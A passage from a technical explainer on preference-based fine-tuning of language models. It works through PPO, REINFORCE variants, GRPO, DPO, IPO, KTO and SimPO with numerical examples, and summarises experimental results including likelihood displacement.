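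| Optimum, beta = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

At a beta of 1, always writing B would be worse than not training at all. Its reward of 2.00 minus a penalty of 1.20 gives a score of 0.80, whereas the unchanged reference model scores 1.10 with no penalty. The highest possible score is 1.33.

At the optimum, the reward minus its share of the penalty is the same for every response. This is 1 − ln(0.36/0.5) for A, 2 − ln(0.59/0.3) for B, and 0 − ln(0.05/0.2) for C. With unrounded probabilities, all three equal about 1.33. If one were higher, the policy could improve the objective by producing that response more often.

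With a beta of 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by the labellers' odds. The reference model writes B 0.6 times as often as A, and under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer B to A by 2.72 to 1. The new policy therefore writes B 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 times as often as A. A smaller beta exaggerates the labellers' preference, and with no penalty at all the policy writes only B. Raheja and Pochhi warn that such a policy ignores minority preferences, which here are those of the 27% of labellers who prefer A.

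### One update of proximal policy optimisation

The formula for π* describes the best policy but gives no practical way to build it, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so training uses a sample of responses instead.

Policy-gradient methods let the policy write a response, score it, and then make that response more likely if it did well. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters for the fastest improvement. The average reward is Σ π(y)R(y), and since ∇π = π∇log π, its gradient is

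E[ R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x) ]

This is an average over the policy's own responses, so a batch of them gives a noisy estimate. If every reward is positive, for example, each update makes whatever the policy has just written more likely, good or bad, and the better responses gain at the expense of the worse only over many updates. Subtracting a baseline, such as the policy's usual reward, reduces the noise without biasing the estimate. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting a constant cancel out on average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

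*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the version that both OpenAI teams used on language models. One PPO update goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts for InstructGPT). The program records the probability of every token under this policy, now called π_old.
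2. The reward model scores each finished response. The program subtracts the KL penalty token by token, so the score arrives at the last token and the penalty along the way.
3. A second network, the critic, predicts from each unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The program compares these predictions with what actually followed and gives each token an advantage, A_t, which is positive if things went better than the critic expected.
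4. The program adjusts the policy to increase the average, over all tokens, of

   min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

   where ρ_t is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under π_old. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, the value used for InstructGPT.
5. The program trains the critic to predict the observed rewards better, discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy.

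Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.6. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective from 0.6 to 0.72. Raising it further brings no gain, because the clipped ratio stays at 1.2. For a token with the same starting probability but a negative advantage, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, which matters when a probability moves in the wrong direction. If updates for other tokens lower the first token's probability to 0.05, the unclipped value is 0.3 and the clipped value is 0.48. The formula uses 0.3, so raising the probability again still increases the objective.

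Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each step by comparing it with π_old, which changes with every batch. The KL penalty limits the total change over training, because it compares the policy with the reference model, which stays fixed. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a limit on the size of each update that required more computation to enforce in earlier methods.

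Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best of several KL penalties between successive policies averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39.

### Simpler updates

PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that most of this machinery prevents a kind of instability that language models don't have. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent and concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point, so its updates are much less erratic than those of a simulated robot, which starts from random behaviour and can be ruined by one bad update.

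Their experiments support this. One setting in PPO controls how much the advantages depend on the critic's predictions, which are steady but may be wrong, rather than on the rewards received, which are noisy but unbiased. Reward climbed higher as the researchers relied less on the critic. Removing clipping made no meaningful difference, and when it was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

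The alternative is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, it treats the whole response as one action with one reward, since the reward model judges only complete responses anyway. The baseline can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. If four attempts produce A, B, A and C, with rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 0, then:

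- the other three responses average 0.67 for B, so its advantage is 1.33;
- they average 1 for each A, so its advantage is 0;
- they average 1.33 for C, so its advantage is −1.33.

The update makes B more likely and C less likely without a critic, but generating several responses to each prompt takes time. A basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate on summaries and dialogue, using Llama and Pythia models. RLOO did better than PPO, DPO and RAFT on every combination of model and dataset.

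Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which in this example gives advantages of 1.41 for B, 0 for each A and −1.41 for C. It keeps PPO's clipping. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Four rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 would produce the same advantages. GRPO does away with the critic, but it still needs a reward model for qualities that only people can judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true only where something else can supply the reward, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

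### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested learning from comparisons on tasks with a known reward. They hid this reward from the learning system and used it to measure the result. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds over each pair. For comparison, the researchers also ran the system with a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and they trained ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

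On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Training with 1,400 simulated comparisons worked slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than simulated ones, apparently because people were asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

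Seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each. Training on simulated comparisons came close to or matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but not on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human comparisons, the system did not get past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gave that algorithm little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

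Each result with human labellers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. The costs were low enough to make the method practical. Five thousand comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of labelling, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues applied the full three-step method to summaries. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts, each summarised by the person who wrote it, and kept 123,169 after filtering for quality and for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers worked in large batches between rounds of training, and the researchers regularly gave them feedback on their judgements. Labellers and researchers had often disagreed about quality in Ziegler and colleagues' earlier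 project. In this one, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

The main test was how often people preferred a model's summary to the one by the person who wrote the post. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter version trained on human feedback did better still. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

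Some of this advantage came from length, because training on feedback made the summaries longer. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate by about 5 points, to around 65% for the larger model, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model. The policies also transferred well to news articles. Without any training on news, the larger one wrote summaries almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned to summarise it.

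The experiment does not show whether comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than written examples. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have people spend as much effort writing high-quality summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

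### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. Labellers preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

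The results could have been biased towards InstructGPT because the judges came from the group whose preferences it had learned, and because customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of it. But labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together produced these gains with less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, but they damaged some of the model's other abilities. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better on all four.

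| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with original training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused only part of the decline in performance. On DROP, the model trained only to imitate example answers had already lost most of what the PPO model lost, but on translation most of the decline appeared only with PPO.

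The last column shows the version OpenAI called InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a term to the objective that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. This recovered much of the loss on reading comprehension and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labellers' preferences. The DROP score barely recovered in this test, though the gap was only about 2 points when the prompt included worked examples.

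Strengthening the KL penalty instead, to hold the policy closer to where it started, did not fully recover the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward fell sharply. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raising beta as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value.

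## Training directly on the comparisons

DPO trains the policy directly on labellers' comparisons, without a separate reward model or a search for the policy that scores best against it. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula that gives the best policy for a reward and inverted it, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. That reward predicts how labellers would judge any pair of responses, so a developer can train the policy until the predictions match the labels.

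### From the best policy to a loss

For a reward r, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing both sides by π_ref(y|x), taking logarithms and multiplying by beta gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. If y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, subtracting one reward from the other leaves

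β log( π*(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π*(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

In the three-response example, with a beta of 1, Z was 3.78 and its logarithm is 1.33.

| Response | Reference model | Best policy | Log of the ratio | Log of the ratio + ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 | 0 |

The last column recovers the original rewards. Without ln Z, every reward is 1.33 too low, but B's reward still exceeds A's by 0.67 − (−0.33) = 1.

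The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less. To get the DPO loss, Rafailov and colleagues put implicit rewards where the reward model's loss has scores:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

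They also proved that this substitution loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt also lead to the same best policy, and each such family contains exactly one implicit reward. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but a real network has limited flexibility. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can produce a different policy from RLHF when the network cannot express the true reward.

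The derivation extends to rankings. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Z(x) cancels at every step, so a developer with rankings like InstructGPT's could train on each full ranking instead of splitting it into pairs.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

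−β × σ( r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c) ) × [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which cancels the minus sign. The bracket then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The middle factor is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong answer, the same weight as in reward model training. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

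Beta scales the push and also determines how soon it fades. The predicted win rate reaches 95% when the implicit rewards differ by 3, which requires the log-ratios to differ by 30 at a beta of 0.1 but only by 6 at a beta of 0.5. A larger beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

Suppose the reference model assigns a chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is 0.69 and the middle factor is 0.5. Later in training, the policy assigns them −58 and −54. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.4, the predicted win rate is 65%, the loss is 0.44 and the middle factor is 0.35.

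Conflicting labels push the implicit rewards in opposite directions. If 73% of labellers choose B over A, training settles where B's implicit reward is 1 higher than A's. At that point, each vote for B has a weight of 0.27 and each vote for A has a weight of 0.73, so the 73 votes for B in every 100 balance the 27 for A.

### Running it

A developer needs four things.

- Comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Ideally the reference model wrote both responses.
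- A reference model, normally the supervised model that wrote them. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses. Skipping supervised fine-tuning is risky: Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found that models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent entire conversations.
- A value for beta. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.
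- A learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Their default was 10⁻⁶, reached gradually over the first 150 steps, with 64 comparisons per step. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who give 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the default for models with 8 billion parameters, found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting.

Each step requires four log-probabilities per comparison, one for each of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. The policy generates no text during training, which saves much of the time that PPO takes.

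The loss should start at 0.69. Any other value means that the policy and the reference model differ when they should be identical. A developer can then plot the average implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, ideally only the average for rejected responses falls, but both fall if the learning rate is too high. Chosen responses can also lose probability for other reasons. Another useful measure is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

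None of these numbers measures the quality of what the policy writes. In *SimPO*, which introduces a variant of DPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that raising one setting improved held-out accuracy, but the win rate of the model's responses first rose and then fell. The loss does not measure the KL divergence either. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimal solution, not before training reaches it. It is therefore useful to have the policy answer some test prompts from time to time during training, and to check the answers for quality, length and distance from the reference model.

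### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew. GPT-2 large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores turned each set of four into six comparisons. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given KL divergence. It even outperformed PPO trained on the classifier's scores. That PPO's reward had no errors, so its lower result must have come from the optimisation.

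Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

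Which method GPT-4 preferred depended on its prompt. When human volunteers compared summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concise summaries, but only 47% when it did not. The researchers used the conciseness prompt for their main results because it matched the human win rates better. With either prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

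The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations. With GPT-4 again as judge, DPO's responses beat the ones labellers had originally chosen and were about as good as those a reward model picked as the best of 128 attempts. The experiment had no working PPO model for comparison. The researchers tried a public one but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia model, and they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute. Together, the paper's experiments showed that DPO works and is simple to run on models that were small even in 2023, but they tested it against PPO only on sentiment and summaries.

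### Labels that all agree: IPO

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference is certain only if the gap in reward is infinite, so if every labeller prefers B to A, the best policy never writes A, whatever the value of beta. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It arises even when people disagree, because datasets have so few labels per pair. A pair with one label always looks unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer B, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time.

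RLHF has some protection, since reward models in practice underfit such data and give finite scores. DPO gives that up along with the reward model, although stopping training early helps. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that labellers prefer the policy's response to one from the model that supplied the data, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. A probability can't exceed 1, so no response can earn an unlimited reward. For a set of comparisons, the loss becomes

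loss = ( log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

(The original also multiplies the square by τ, which does not change where the minimum is.) DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's is lowest when the gap is 1/(2τ), so training narrows any larger gap.

When the reference model writes two responses equally often and labellers always prefer the same one, DPO's best policy gives that response a probability of 1 at any beta. IPO's gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 when τ is 0.1, 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.51 when τ is 10. If only 73% of labellers prefer it, IPO's best gap between the two log-probabilities falls to 46% of the 1/(2τ) target, because 46% is the difference between 73% and 27%.

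The fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that it strengthens the training signal on pairs where the true gap is small and weakens it where one response is far better. The target is also relative to the reference model. In the earlier pair, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one. With τ at 0.1, a policy with zero IPO loss would narrow that gap by only 5 and would still write the rejected response about 150 times as often as the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states this limitation as a general result. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the probabilities of both responses can rise or fall together, since the loss depends only on the gap.

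Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. One problem had three actions and a single comparison for each pair. DPO always ended up choosing the overall winner, however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. This result confirms the theory, but it is little evidence of whether language models trained with IPO write better answers.

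### One response at a time: KTO

A user who clicks thumbs-down has judged one response, and DPO cannot use that judgement without a second response to compare it with. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for such labels. Its name comes from the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for a single response is

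- λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) ] if the label is good,
- λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) ] if the label is bad,

where r is log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and z is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training raises good responses above z and pushes bad ones below it. If the policy makes a good response more likely by some crude change that affects everything it writes, z rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing z properly would mean generating new text, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

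The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between good and bad responses. With one good response for every ten bad ones, the recommended settings are λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15.

Unlike DPO, KTO also gives little weight to very surprising labels. When DPO's implicit reward favours the rejected response by 3, the pair gets a weight of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Under KTO, a response that is 3 on the wrong side of the baseline, after scaling by beta, gets a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.25 at the baseline. The low weight helps when the label is a mistake, but it also means KTO may never learn hard examples that are labelled correctly.

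To compare KTO and DPO on the same data, the researchers split each comparison into one good and one bad response. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good responses. With another dataset, they kept only one response per prompt for KTO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way won 63% of comparisons against the dataset's own answers, and one trained with DPO on all the pairs won 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so it is safest to conclude that KTO did about as well with 72% less data.

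The same study also tested a cruder method, which gave every chosen response a reward of 1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on the fixed data with PPO's clipped objective. It did surprisingly well, matching DPO on all but the largest of the seven models. But on models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods compared improved much on supervised fine-tuning, so differences between them would be hard to detect.

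*MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO's single labels to factual accuracy in reasoning models.

### Length and the reference model: SimPO

In the worked pair, the policy assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −58 and the rejected one −54. DPO's implicit reward ranks them correctly because, relative to the reference model, the chosen response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Yet the policy is about 55 times as likely to write the rejected response. Meng and colleagues found that the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

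Their method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), uses that average as the reward and drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a margin by which the chosen response has to lead. Suppose both responses in the pair have 40 tokens. Their averages are −1.45 and −1.35. With a beta of 2 and a γ of 1, the expression in brackets is −2.9 + 2.7 − 1 = −1.2 and the loss is 1.46, so SimPO pushes hard on a pair that DPO treats as mostly learned. (Beta multiplies an average here, so its values are not comparable with DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5.)

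Dividing by length matters because a response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. At an average of −1.5 per token, a response of 100 tokens totals −150 and one of 200 tokens totals −300. If the longer one is the chosen response, training on totals has to raise its probability greatly to put it ahead. Without the division, SimPO's models produced long, repetitive text, and their win rate in one set-up fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Removing only the margin lowered it to 16.8%.

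Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with the other methods on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates. "Base" models had supervised fine-tuning on public data, and "Instruct" models are the versions their developers had already trained as assistants.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
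|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 33.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO came first each time, while IPO and KTO did worse than plain DPO. This conflicts with Ethayarajh and colleagues' results, where KTO was ahead. Each team found its own method best. Meng and colleagues tuned every method carefully, but their judge was a language model, and the order changed somewhat on other tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, IPO beat DPO on Llama-3-8B Base. On a third test, MT-Bench, the methods scored nearly the same.

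Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. DPO can achieve much of the same saving, because the reference model never changes and developers can compute its log-probabilities separately from training, though few do.

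The greater risk is drift, because nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse and measured a fairly small KL divergence, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing gets worse.

### Fresh comparisons: iterative and online DPO

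All these losses work on a fixed set of comparisons, which goes out of date as the policy changes. The labellers judged responses from the starting model or another model, and the trained policy may produce responses that nobody has compared. Raheja and Pochhi point out that good responses missing from the data provide no training signal.

Iterative DPO collects new data between rounds. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a labeller or a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and the developer runs DPO on the new pairs before starting again. Online DPO shortens the rounds until each batch of comparisons comes from the latest policy. Both methods lose some of DPO's simplicity because the policy has to generate new responses and a person or a model has to judge them, but the update still uses the same supervised loss and needs no critic.

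Meng and colleagues did one round of this for their Instruct models. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a separate ranking model called PairRM selected the best and the worst for training. A stronger ranker improved the results significantly. With it, SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B's length-adjusted win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%.

Some versions also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which weakens the penalty. In the three-response example, one round at a beta of 1 multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward), and a second round multiplies the results by exp(reward) again. The policy's probabilities are then 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, the same as after a single round at a beta of 0.5. After ten rounds, the effective beta is 0.1. A developer who wants to limit the total change has to keep the original reference model or measure the divergence from it.

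When new comparisons are too expensive, developers can make more passes over the old ones. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained this way with DPO drifts steadily away from the reference model and overfits. They add PPO's clipping and an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss. Over repeated passes, their method kept divergence from the reference model substantially lower than DPO did, with similar or better accuracy on preferences, but the largest model they trained had only about 1 billion parameters.

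## Where DPO fails and how to choose between the methods

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the policy's responses get worse. This can happen when the two responses in a pair are too similar, when the network cannot express the reward behind the labels, or when the policy drifts towards responses that nobody compared. RLHF gives some protection against the last two problems, but it takes more compute and is harder to tune.

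### The chosen response can become less likely

Suppose that, with a beta of 0.1, training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. The implicit rewards are then −0.1 and −0.3, a gap of 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. But the policy now generates the chosen response 37% as often as before, and the rejected one 5% as often. Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability these two lost has gone to other responses, which nobody has judged.

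In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that a single comparison is enough to produce it. Each of their prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was one token long. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

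| Model | Label | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah" and "yes", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
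| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. But when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, tokens with the opposite meaning often became more likely.

This happens because a language model's last layer holds a vector for each token, and a token scores highly if its vector points the same way as the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a toy version, each vector is a single number, with No at −1, Never at −1.5 and Yes at +1. If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is +0.5, so DPO pushes the state towards Yes. The scores then change in proportion to −0.5 for No, −0.75 for Never and +0.5 for Yes. No gains on Never, as the label requires, but Yes gains on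 both.

Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure for longer responses, called the CHES score. It adds up the model's internal states along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They ran DPO on sets of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI labels. The higher the CHES scores in a set, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, though in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

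Displacement made two models refuse unsafe requests less often, even though the researchers were training them only to refuse. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every training prompt, a judge model marked the refusals, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a ranking model chose the preferred one. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

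Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a similar pattern in SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks each response as safe or unsafe. A DPO model gave safe responses 71.8% of the time. Dropping the pairs with two unsafe responses raised this to 80.8% and made the model more helpful. Also dropping the pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, but the gain in helpfulness disappeared. The researchers attributed the improvement in safety to cleaner data, though the similarity of the dropped pairs might also explain it.

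A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be a good sign. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that scores three responses by their features, with the second response halfway between the other two. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. Suppose labellers compare only the first two and prefer the second. The policy can favour the second over the first only by favouring the third even more, so training might change the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen response has become less likely, but if people would like the third response best, the policy has generalised correctly.

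### Repairs for falling probabilities

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the logarithms in the loss give the rejected response too much influence. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, raising the chosen response's probability to 1 widens the gap between the log-ratios by only 0.92. Cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.01 widens it by 2.30, and every further tenfold cut adds another 2.30. Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore drive the loss towards zero on its own.

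They analyse three repairs:

- adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, with a weight α;
- DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model;
- their own method, Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities.

With an equal mixture, the probability BDPO uses for the rejected response cannot fall below half its starting value, so suppressing that response can widen the gap by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The table applies each loss to the opening example, where the two log-probabilities fell by 1 and 3.

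| Loss | Change in the loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.095 |
| DPO with a supervised term, α = 1 | +0.905 |
| DPOP, penalty weight 5 | +0.161 |
| BDPO, equal mixture | +0.018 |

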